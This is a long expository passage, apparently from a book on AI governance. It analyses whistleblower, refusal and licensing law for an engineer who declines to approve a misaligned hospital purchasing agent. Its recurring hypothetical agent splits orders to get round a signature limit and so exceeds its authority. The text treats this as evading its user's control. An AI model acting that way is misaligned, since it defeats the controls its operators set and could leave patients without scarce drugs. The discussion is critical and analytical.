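If the hospital engineer refuses to approve the purchasing agent and her managers dismiss her, she may have no legal claim. American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason or none unless a statute, a contract or a court-made exception forbids it, so she would need one that covers her refusal. Fewer laws protect refusal than protect reporting, and most of the new ones on AI cover only staff at AI laboratories.

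| Law | Protects reporting? | Protects refusing? | Covers the hospital engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act, by certain staff | No | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Suspected illegality | If taking part would break a law | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Suspected illegality or public danger | On the same grounds | Yes |
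| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Suspected illegality or public danger | Suspected illegality only | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | No | Yes |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Suspected illegality or a poor response to public danger | No | Yes, as drafted |
| Federal workplace safety law, with 29 CFR 1977.12 | Dangers to staff | To avoid death or serious injury at work | Yes, but not for dangers to patients |
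| Energy Reorganization Act | Nuclear safety concerns | Unlawful nuclear practices | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Group complaints about working conditions | Group stoppages over working conditions | If her employer is private and she is not a manager or supervisor |

### The new AI laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code bars them from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The section doesn't mention refusing to work.

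The definitions narrow this protection a good deal. Section 1107, also on FindLaw, defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its user's control. An agent that splits orders to avoid a signature is arguably evading its user's control, but a missed delivery of drugs would not injure more than 50 people at once, and the hospital is not a frontier developer. A product engineer at a laboratory might not qualify either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that "covered employee" could mean a large share of a laboratory's staff or only part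 of its safety team.

To be protected, the employee must also make the disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, although contact with METR was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

SB 53 protects reports of safety failures or inadequate security only when they reveal a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from the California legal publisher CEB, describes the protection too broadly when it lists "disclosing internal safety failures" and "raising concerns about inadequate security protocols" among the protected acts. Only covered employees can rely on SB 53 to report a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* states that "all employees are now protected",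 which is right for reports of illegality because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, but too broad for other reports. Serious injuries count toward the threshold for catastrophic danger as well as deaths, so the Institute for Law & AI's summary describes the law too narrowly when it gives the threshold as fifty deaths.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds no protections for employees. The official list of its sections, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), includes none on whistleblowers. The bill's full text, published by the New York State Senate, lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new state office but creates no private right to sue. This gap matters less because the Act leaves existing rights intact and New York's general whistleblower law is unusually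 strong.

Illinois lawmakers sent a similar act, SB 315, to the governor in June 2026. Its whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This act too helps people who report, by protecting covered employees at frontier developers and by amending the Illinois Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that someone has broken the new law (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

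In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects almost anyone who reports a breach they learned of through work, including contractors and former staff, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had other reasons. A "breach" can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. But the directive doesn't protect engineers who refuse to deploy a system, or who report a danger that breaches none of the listed laws.

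### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress, would help the hospital engineer much more than SB 53 does. It would protect reports of an "AI violation", which includes failing to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public health or safety. She could report to a regulator, a member of Congress or her own supervisor. If she won a retaliation claim, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

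The federal AI whistleblower bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work. That would include a hospital group, although Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as protecting workers at AI companies. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, so a hospital that bought a finished ordering package might argue that the bill didn't apply.

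*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says a later version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, attached to the annual defence bill, extended protection to contractors, but the original Act already covers them. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin) describes the test for protection as good faith. The Act requires a reasonable belief, which a sincere but careless engineer might not have.

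Like SB 53, the bill has no clause on refusal. If the engineer told her manager that the agent might miss orders for scarce drugs and then declined to sign, the bill would protect the warning but not the refusal.

The bill may have to be reintroduced, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and bills that have not passed lapse with it. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Supporters could still attach the protections to the defence bill before Congress ends. If they don't, reintroduction seems likely given the support from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, includes AI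 whistleblower protections in his agenda, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain, according to the same article.

The campaign group AIWI also proposes changing the text to let courts act against retaliation before a case ends, and to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

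### Why refusal usually requires a broken law or a danger to the worker

In June 1974 a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen that hung below the overhead conveyors to catch falling parts. Twelve days later a foreman ordered two other men, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, onto the screen. They refused, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands.

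A federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, protects some employees who refuse dangerous work. The employee must refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in her position would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to get an inspector to deal with it. Where possible, she must also have asked her employer to correct the danger. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). It noted that workers cannot use the regulation to make an employer fix the hazard, and that a worker who relies on it risks dismissal if a court later finds that she acted unreasonably.

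The danger must threaten the worker who refuses, so a threat to patients does not count. California's rules have a similar focus. Section 6310 of the Labor Code, as quoted in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), protects complaints about employees' safety or health. A state law on emergencies defines an unsafe workplace by the danger to a person who enters or stays there, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

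Other laws protect refusal when the work is illegal. The Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear industry employees who refuse to take part in a practice that nuclear law forbids, provided they have told the employer what they think is illegal. Section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code covers every industry but applies only if taking part "would result in a violation" of a law or regulation. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), an appeals court held that the employee must show that the work would have broken a law, so an employee who makes an honest mistake about the law can lose the protection. Illinois law is more lenient about mistakes. Since 2025, the state's Whistleblower Act has protected an employee who refuses because she believes in good faith that taking part would be illegal. The Act also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public,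 but it does not protect refusals on that ground.

These limits are understandable. A court can decide whether an employer broke a rule without deciding how the employer should run its business, and few people think an employment contract should oblige anyone to risk her life. A broader right would let employees refuse work over disputed predictions about other people's safety, and courts would have to judge those predictions.

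Misalignment often falls outside both grounds. No general law forbids a company from deploying a model that sometimes exceeds its authority. The harm falls on customers or patients, not the engineer, and before launch it hasn't happened yet.

An older case shows how much an employee's protection depends on an existing rule. Richard Green inspected parts for a California company that supplied aircraft manufacturers. He complained that it was shipping parts that had failed his inspections, and it later dismissed him. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let his claim proceed under a court-made exception to at-will employment. It held that federal aviation safety regulations expressed a public policy, and that his employer could not punish him for upholding it. No comparable regulation sets how reliable the model behind a hospital's AI purchasing agent must be.

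Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, refused to keep working on a liquid medicine for diarrhoea because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She said the company demoted her, and she resigned. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against her. Experts disagreed about saccharin, and the company still needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission before testing the drug on people. The majority feared "chaos" if a single researcher could decide by her own conscience whether a project continued, although it accepted that a professional code might sometimes support a claim like hers. Six years later New Jersey passed a whistleblower law that protects employees who refuse to take part in practices they reasonably believe are incompatible with a clear public policy on health or safety.

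Pierce's case is closer to the hospital engineer's than Green's is. Pierce and the engineer both objected to a product before launch, on professional grounds, with evidence that a competent colleague might dispute. The engineer might have a stronger case than Pierce on one point, because no regulator has to approve the purchasing agent before it can harm anyone.

### Refusing as a group

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In January 1959 seven machinists walked out of a bitterly cold workshop in Baltimore, and their employer dismissed them. The Supreme Court held in 1962 that the Act protected the walkout, even though the machinists had not first made a specific demand. The Act excludes public employees, independent contractors, supervisors and managers. An engineer with enough authority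 over a product or team may count as a supervisor or manager.

An objection to a product's safety usually does not count as a dispute about working conditions. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets didn't mention it. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled similarly in 2004 in the case of staff at a New York nursing home who had called a state hotline about excessive heat. The Board decided that their complaint was about the residents' conditions, not their own.

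The hospital engineer and her colleagues would therefore have a better claim if their complaint also concerned their jobs. They might object that managers hold them responsible for orders they can't check, or that correcting the agent's mistakes means unpaid overtime. If those problems are real, the complaint is about working conditions, even if concern for patients prompted it. But the Supreme Court said in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that at some point the connection between a complaint and the employees' jobs becomes too weak for the law to protect it.

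Even then, the group could lose its protection by refusing only part of its work. When employees stay at work and draw their pay but refuse selected tasks, the Board generally treats this as an unprotected "partial strike". The three engineers who agree not to sign the approval form but do the rest of their work might fall into this category. The machinists had a stronger legal position because they stopped work altogether, even though refusing one signature would harm the employer much less. The engineers need a labour lawyer's advice before agreeing to such a refusal, since the Board's decisions can change with its membership.

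### The hospital engineer in California

Suppose the engineer works for a private hospital group in California. She tells her manager in writing that the agent splits orders and could leave patients without scarce drugs, and then refuses to sign. SB 53 doesn't apply to her employer. Section 1102.5 protects her report if she reasonably believes the deployment breaks a law, but the signature limit is probably only an internal rule.

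A California health care law, section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code, protects her better. It forbids hospitals to retaliate against employees who complain about the quality of care, services or conditions, even if the complaint doesn't allege anything illegal. If the hospital knows about her complaint and punishes her within 120 days of it, the law presumes that the punishment was retaliation. She would have to connect the agent with patient care, which is easier if it handles scarce drugs than if it handles gloves. The section covers complaints and investigations, so it may not protect her refusal to sign.

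Managers could exploit this gap by saying they dismissed her for refusing an assignment, not for her report. *Lawson v. PPG*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, shows how courts handle disputed motives under section 1102.5. Wallen Lawson said he lost his job after reporting, and refusing to join, a scheme to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours so his company would not have to buy it back. The company blamed poor performance. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the court held that an employee must first show that retaliation was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

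The hospital might meet that heavy burden by showing that it dismisses anyone who refuses to complete an approval form. An unprotected refusal could then defeat a claim based on a protected report. The engineer can reduce this risk by reporting the fault separately, before she refuses, and by offering to sign an accurate statement about the agent instead of the form.

The outcome changes if taking part would be illegal. Suppose she works for a public body that must invite bids for purchases above a certain sum. California law forbids state agencies from wilfully splitting purchases to evade this duty, and many other public buyers must follow similar rules. If managers knew that the agent split purchases this way and deployed it anyway, section 1102.5(c) might protect her refusal, even if the agent were only buying gloves. Section 1102.5 would probably not protect her at all if she were an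 independent contractor.

### New York and Illinois

New York law would protect the engineer best. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate) protects an employee who reports an activity, policy or practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" such an activity, policy or practice. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* shows that until 2022 the section protected a refusal only if the activity violated a law. The 2022 amendment also extended protection to many independent contractors.

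Her refusal to approve the agent for scarce drugs has a good chance of qualifying. In a 2010 case about a federal whistleblower, an appeals court judged whether a danger was substantial and specific by how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. New York's courts don't have to follow that approach, but it is a sensible guide. She could make her case on all three points if the agent split 14 of 60 large orders in her tests, managers planned to launch it in two weeks, and one missed order could injure a patient. She could not do that for gloves backed by reserve stock. Managers might argue that a planned deployment is not yet a "practice" of the hospital, though a decision to launch could still be a policy.

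She can refuse without going to a regulator. Before telling a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to notify her employer, according to Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025). The law has exceptions, including one for an imminent and serious danger. Section 740 doesn't give her a veto, so the hospital can ask another engineer to sign, provided it doesn't punish her for declining.

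Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states whose laws mostly protect only reports of illegality, but Illinois is also an exception, at least for reports. Illinois law would protect the engineer if she warned a supervisor or public body about the danger to patients, even if she didn't name a broken law. But it would protect her refusal to sign only if she believed in good faith that signing would help to break a law. For example, if she sincerely thought that the agent's drug orders would breach pharmacy regulations, the law would protect her refusal even if she was wrong.

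### Germany

In Germany, by contrast, employers with more than ten staff generally need a recognised reason to dismiss someone who has worked for them for more than six months. Refusing a lawful instruction can be such a reason, usually after a warning.

Germany implemented the EU directive in its Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023. To be protected, a report that the agent splits orders would need to concern a crime or a breach of a law that that Act or EU rules cover. Hospital purchasing is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a purchasing agent that acts improperly may not breach any law. The engineer's position could be stronger if she were working on the emergency department's triage tool, because the list includes emergency triage of patients. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a report that the hospital was ignoring them would fall under Article 87. French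 law is broader because it also protects people who report threats to the general interest that involve no illegality.

German courts give some protection to a refusal based on conscience. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a doctor who refused to work on an anti-nausea drug that his company thought might also be useful against radiation sickness in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer may not assign work that forces an employee into a serious conflict of conscience if it can reasonably avoid it. But if the employer has no other suitable work, it may be able to dismiss the employee.

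This rule is a poor fit for an engineer who objects to a misaligned model on professional grounds. To use it, she would have to show a serious moral conflict. Even if she did, the hospital could give her other work and launch the agent.

### Whether to extend protection to refusal

The strongest reason to protect refusal is that a law limited to reporting leaves the engineer unprotected when she acts on her own report. She can safely warn her managers that the agent might harm patients, but they can then order her to certify it and punish her if she refuses. Refusing is also less disruptive than many of the reports these laws protect.

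Legal protection also lowers the expected cost of refusing. In the earlier example, an engineer thought that objecting raised her chance of losing her job by 20 percentage points. Losing it would cost her $80,000, so her expected loss was $16,000. If she would then win a claim with probability w and recover R, her expected loss would be 0.2 × ($80,000 − w × R).

| Assumed legal position | Chance of winning | Amount recovered | Expected loss |
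|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | $0 | $16,000 |
| Only reporting protected; employer blames the refusal | 10% | $80,000 | $14,400 |
| Refusal also protected | 40% | $80,000 | $9,600 |
| Refusal protected, with double lost pay | 40% | $160,000 | $3,200 |

The probabilities are invented and the calculation ignores the years a case can take, but it suggests that the wording of the protection matters as much as the size of the award. If employers can defeat most claims by blaming the refusal, doubling the award from $80,000 to $160,000 would only reduce the expected loss from $14,400 to $12,800. Fines on employers may add little. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a $10,000 civil penalty would hardly deter a laboratory with annual revenue above $500 million.

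There are serious objections to protecting refusals. A report leaves the decision with managers, but a refusal can take it away from them if nobody else is qualified to sign. Engineers make mistakes, and by the earlier calculation, mistaken stops become common when many people can each block a product. A manager who doubted an engineer's competence might hesitate to discipline her if she had recently refused something. Juries would have to decide whether her fears about a model were reasonable, with experts testifying on both sides.

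These objections count more against a right to stop a product than against a right to keep one's job after refusing to approve it. New York already protects refusals without giving employees a veto, and the nuclear statute requires employees to explain their refusal first. The federal bill could adopt both features by adding one clause. The clause would protect a person who refuses to take part in a deployment that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger, once she has told her employer why. Managers could still overrule her, move her to equivalent work at the same pay, or discipline her for unrelated failings.

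Refusing to sign may deserve stronger protection than refusing to do other work. If the engineer stops building the ordering connection, the hospital loses labour it is paying for, but if she declines to certify an agent she thinks is unfit, it loses only a statement she believes is false.

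## What professional codes and other occupations already provide

If the hospital engineer tells her managers that professional standards forbid her to approve the purchasing agent, they may reasonably ask which standards she means. She doesn't need a licence to build software, so no licensing board sets rules for her as one does for the hospital's doctors. She can cite voluntary codes and point to other occupations in which people halt or decline work without resigning.

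### Three codes of ethics

The current code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), a society for computing professionals, calls for "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. Under principle 2.5, a system whose future risks cannot be reliably predicted requires frequent reassessment as it changes in use, "or it should not be deployed". This applies to an AI purchasing agent whose provider can change the underlying model without notice. Principle 2.6 makes a professional's own ethical judgement the final guide in deciding whether to work on an assignment. The code also requires her to report signs of risk, but to assess the situation carefully first, because a misguided report can itself do harm.

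The ACM code therefore permits refusal on almost any ethical ground. It comes close to requiring refusal when managers want to launch an unpredictable system without ever reviewing it afterward, but it doesn't specify who has to stop them.

ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, published a separate code for software engineers in 1999. Its most useful clause for the hospital engineer is 1.03, which allows engineers to approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe", meets its specifications, passes appropriate tests, and does not reduce people's quality of life or privacy or harm the environment.

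This puts the burden of proof on the person who approves, as the Challenger engineers needed. By the earlier calculation, 100 tests without a failure are compatible with up to 1,200 failures a month. An engineer with only that evidence has no well-founded belief that the agent can safely order scarce drugs on its own, so she must withhold approval even though she has never seen it fail. Other clauses forbid managers from asking an engineer to breach the code or punishing anyone for expressing ethical concerns.

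The same code has a large loophole. Its duties apply only "as appropriate", so a manager can always argue that a deadline makes strict compliance inappropriate. Some qualification is unavoidable, though, since no one could honestly call a large program perfectly safe.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wrote its code for engineers of every kind. When managers overrule an engineer's judgement and endanger life or property, the code requires her to report it to her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Her duties to refuse concern signing plans. She must not sign plans that are outside her competence or that she did not direct and control. She also must not complete or sign plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards, and if her employer insists, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

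Read literally, the rule on direction and control would stop the hospital engineer from signing for the whole agent, because she had no part in training the model. For projects with many parts, NSPE allows one engineer to sign for the entire project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have signed for theirs. This arrangement would suit AI supply chains well, but nobody at the provider signs for the model as fit for hospital purchasing. The engineer could still sign for her instructions, connections and spending limits, and state that no one has signed for the model.

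The duty to withdraw is also hard to apply. A structural engineer can check a beam against the loads in a building code, but there is no such standard for purchasing agents.

| Code | Does it permit refusal? | Does it require refusal? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing professionals, 2018 | Yes, on the professional's own judgement | Arguably, if nobody will reassess an unpredictable system | The society, against its members |
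| Software engineers, 1999 | Yes | Yes, of approval without a well-founded belief that the software is safe | The code names no one |
| Engineers of every kind, revised 2019 | Yes | Yes, of signatures on substandard plans or plans she did not direct | The society, against its members; state boards enforce their own rules, which are often similar |

ACM's enforcement procedure, as it stood in August 2022, shows how little power a professional society has. Anyone can complain about a member, usually within 180 days. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and if ACM's full council hears the case, it can impose a penalty only by a three-quarters vote. An expelled engineer can keep working, and ACM can do nothing to an employer that dismisses an engineer for refusing to deploy a system. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa,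 De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) contrasts this with medicine, where doctors can lose their licence for misconduct.

A shared code doesn't protect an engineer from a colleague who ignores it. In an ethics case that NSPE published, an engineer rejected a shipment of products on safety grounds. His supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him, then dismissed him for insubordination when he went to senior management.

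### Whether reading a code changes decisions

An unenforced code might still influence people who read it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Participants responded to 11 short dilemmas, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure.

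Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any dilemma. In one dilemma, a developer had to choose between taking data home on a personal hard drive and staying late at the office. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 5 chose to take the data home, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If about half of each professional group would choose a given action, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.25/49 + 0.25/56), or about 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 27 points. If a code changed the decisions of one developer in ten, the experiment would probably not have detected it. Both groups had also heard that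 their company valued ethics. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and participants faced no pressure from a manager or deadline to choose otherwise.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. This side result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that familiarity with a scandal changes behaviour, because the students who followed the news may have differed in other ways.

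The experiment gives anyone writing a new code on misaligned models a good reason not to rely on circulating the text. A longer list of principles would not obviously help either, since *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites earlier findings that such codes often lack guidance people can act on. A worked case about an agent that split orders might be more memorable, but the hospital engineer already knows that the agent is unfit for scarce drugs. She needs a rule that changes what happens when she declines to sign, and McNamara and colleagues did not test such a rule.

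### What a seal adds

State law in the US requires a licensed engineer to put a personal seal on the plans for many buildings, bridges and public works. Without the seal, officials will not issue a permit and construction cannot lawfully begin. The seal means that the engineer directed the design work or took full responsibility for it. A developer can dismiss an engineer who refuses to seal the plans, but must then find another who will, and that engineer has the same duties and can also lose their licence for breaching them.

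Engineers can lose their licences for approving work too easily, as happened after two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, killing 114 people. During construction, a change to the rods that held up the walkways had doubled the load on some of the connections. The structural engineers argued that the steel fabricator customarily designed such connections. Missouri's licensing board nevertheless revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

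Gillum and Duncan's argument resembles what many of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said about their place in the AI supply chain. An engineer who seals a design can't assume that a supplier has dealt with the danger. But the Kansas City engineers could themselves have calculated the load on the connections, whereas the hospital engineer can't inspect a closed model. It would be unfair to take away her licence over a hidden fault in the model unless the law also gave her a right to the provider's evidence or let her limit what her seal covered.

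### Why the seal rarely reaches software

Most states exempt engineers from licensing if they work on their own employer's products or facilities. The reasoning is that the company is liable for what it makes and can supervise its own staff. As a result, most people who design cars, phones and industrial machines in the United States need no licence. An agent that a hospital group builds for its own use would probably fall under this exemption in many states, even if those states treated its design as engineering.

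NCEES, the national council that prepares engineering examinations for the states, introduced a licensing examination for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE (2018). Candidates had to pass a general engineering examination beforehand, and IEEE-USA pointed out that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. NCEES withdrew the software examination after April 2019, but software engineers can still take one in computer engineering, which covers software embedded in devices.

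Few people would study for a difficult examination when the law doesn't require the licence for their work, so these numbers do not show that software engineers considered licensing a bad idea. The hospital engineer would likewise gain little from a licence now, because her managers could lawfully launch the agent without her seal.

### New proposals for licensing

Several proposals would give someone formal authority over AI systems, but they differ on who should have it. Security Boulevard's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) quotes a law article that proposes requiring engineers who build commercial AI products to be licensed, to develop technical standards for each field, and to police themselves. The licensing requirement might not cover an agent that a hospital builds for its own purchasing.

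When the US standards institute, NIST, was preparing its guidance on AI risk, NSPE proposed that each project include a licensed engineer or certified individual with authority to approve or reject it. This comes closer to what the engineer needs. In response to a separate draft policy for federal agencies, NSPE recommended outside verification under a professional engineer. Both proposals may still be sound even though NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work from them. NSPE's AI workgroup was still gathering views from engineering firms, insurers and lawyers in the autumn of 2026, according to its *AI and the Licensed Engineer*.

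In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would license independent organisations that verify AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). A licensed verifier might give the hospital better evidence about a model, but the engineer would have no more authority than before. Some legislators want less licensing. A Florida bill described by NSPE would eventually have abolished the state's board of professional engineers.

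Computing professionals have long disagreed about licensing. In 1999 ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers because it considered this premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. Parnas, whose objections to missile defence appear earlier, supported licensing. The main question is whether the field knows enough to set an examination. An AI examination could test whether candidates understand sampling limits, permissions and independent checking, but not yet whether they can certify a model as free of misalignment, because no one has a reliable method for doing so. A licence to approve particular uses, within stated limits, would be easier to defend than a licence to declare models safe.

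### Licensed engineers who rely on AI

Civil engineers already have some guidance on AI tools. In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2025), Hoke, the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM had trained it largely on hypothetical cases and the recommendations of a few doctors at one hospital. In an internal test, it recommended that an imaginary patient with a history of severe bleeding take a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. Hoke knows of no report that the system harmed a real patient, and she credits this to doctors weighing its advice against their own judgement.

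The society's code requires engineers to consider the capabilities and limitations of the technologies they use. In July 2024 its board added a policy that AI cannot be accountable for engineering work or replace a professional engineer's judgement. A civil engineer who accepts an AI system's calculation for a bridge is therefore as responsible for it as if she had done it herself. Hoke also warns that heavy reliance on AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence.

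This guidance supports the hospital engineer when managers tell her that the provider has already tested the model. But it assumes that a professional considers the AI's output before anyone acts on it, as the doctors did with Watson. That is impractical for 40,000 purchasing tasks a month. When an agent acts on its own, the engineer has to apply her judgement beforehand, in deciding its permissions and limits.

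### Stop-work authority

Many companies in construction, energy and manufacturing give their staff stop-work authority, the power to halt a task they believe is unsafe until someone has reviewed it. Workers don't need a licence to use it. Since 2013, US federal rules have required offshore oil operators to give this authority to everyone on a platform. Anyone who sees an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm may stop the work or decline a task without fear of reprisal. Work resumes once the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that no such danger exists. Unlike most legal protection for refusing dangerous work, the federal rule covers dangers to other people.

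Stop-work authority works if a mistaken stop does little harm to the company or the worker. On Toyota's assembly lines, for example, a worker pulls a cord to report a problem and a team leader comes to help. The line halts only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation. The crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig also had stop-work authority in April 2010, but stopping was expensive and the project was weeks behind schedule. The well blew out and 11 people died. Federal investigators counted the failure to stop work after repeated warning signs among the causes.

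Stopping the purchasing agent before launch is easy because staff are still ordering by hand. After launch, stopping it remains easy only if the hospital keeps enough trained staff to take over. If managers move the purchasing team to other jobs in the first month, every later stop becomes harder.

The offshore rule also relies on people noticing danger, and four harmful orders among 40,000 tasks are easy to miss. A numerical trigger would help. With the independent checker described earlier, which catches 90% of harmful orders, the hospital would expect to reject 3.6 a month, or λ = 0.12 a day. If these orders arrive independently, the chance of three or more rejections in one day is

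1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.00026

That is about 1 day in 3,800, so the hospital would stop the agent by chance only about once in ten years. If a new order template made the agent fail on a tenth of its tasks, the checker would reject about 120 orders a day, and the third rejection would probably come within an hour. The hospital could let anyone in purchasing switch off the agent at that point without asking a manager. This rule would catch a sudden change in the agent's behaviour, but not a slight, steady bias.

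### A pilot's power to decline a flight

An airline captain, like an applied engineer, takes responsibility for a complicated machine that other people built. US aviation rules make her, as pilot in command, the final authority over the aircraft's operation. Before an airline's scheduled domestic or international flight, she and a dispatcher must both sign a release, and each may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. This closely resembles clause 1.03 of the software engineers' code, except that the flight cannot lawfully leave without the signatures. The airline may look for another captain, but the same rule would bind the replacement.

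Captains can exercise this power sensibly because they have good information and an agreed standard. A regulator has certified the aircraft's design, and mechanics record faults in a log. A minimum equipment list, which the regulator also approves, sets out which items may be out of order at departure and under what conditions. Captains therefore don't have to decide from first principles whether a broken part matters. They also have an unusually strong motive to be careful, because they will be on board.

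Pilots' power to refuse an aircraft is much less useful when they lack information. Boeing left flight-control software called MCAS out of the pilots' manuals for its 737 MAX. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused the software to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet repeatedly. The crew regained control by switching off the motor that adjusts the tail, but didn't record this in the log. The next morning another crew accepted the aircraft, though they had every right to refuse it, and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

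Most of the conditions that support a captain's decision do not yet hold for AI deployment. No regulator has certified the hospital's underlying model for purchasing, no one has agreed which faults are tolerable, and the provider may know of a problem it has not disclosed. The hospital could partly fill this gap by writing its own equipment list for the agent. The list might allow the agent to keep ordering gloves when its stock figures are an hour old, but not to place any orders when the independent checker is down. Every engineer who reviewed the agent could then use the same list and failure log, so if managers replaced one engineer with another, the second would at least see what had troubled the first.

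### Conscience rules in medicine

Doctors can refuse some procedures because of their moral beliefs. In Great Britain, the Abortion Act 1967 lets staff with a conscientious objection decline to take part in abortions, except when treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects an objecting doctor to tell the patient that she can see someone else and to make sure she has enough information to do so. If the patient can't easily arrange this herself, the doctor must make sure someone arranges it for her.

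Conscientious objection rules in health care work because a willing colleague can usually provide the care. They are also narrow. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that two senior midwives in Glasgow could refuse hands-on participation in abortions, but could not refuse to supervise other staff who took part. A similar rule might not cover an engineer who coordinates a deployment.

Handing the work to a willing colleague is the wrong remedy for misalignment, because patients would still depend on the same faulty agent. Conscience rules are better suited to an objection like Francine's, which was to a client.

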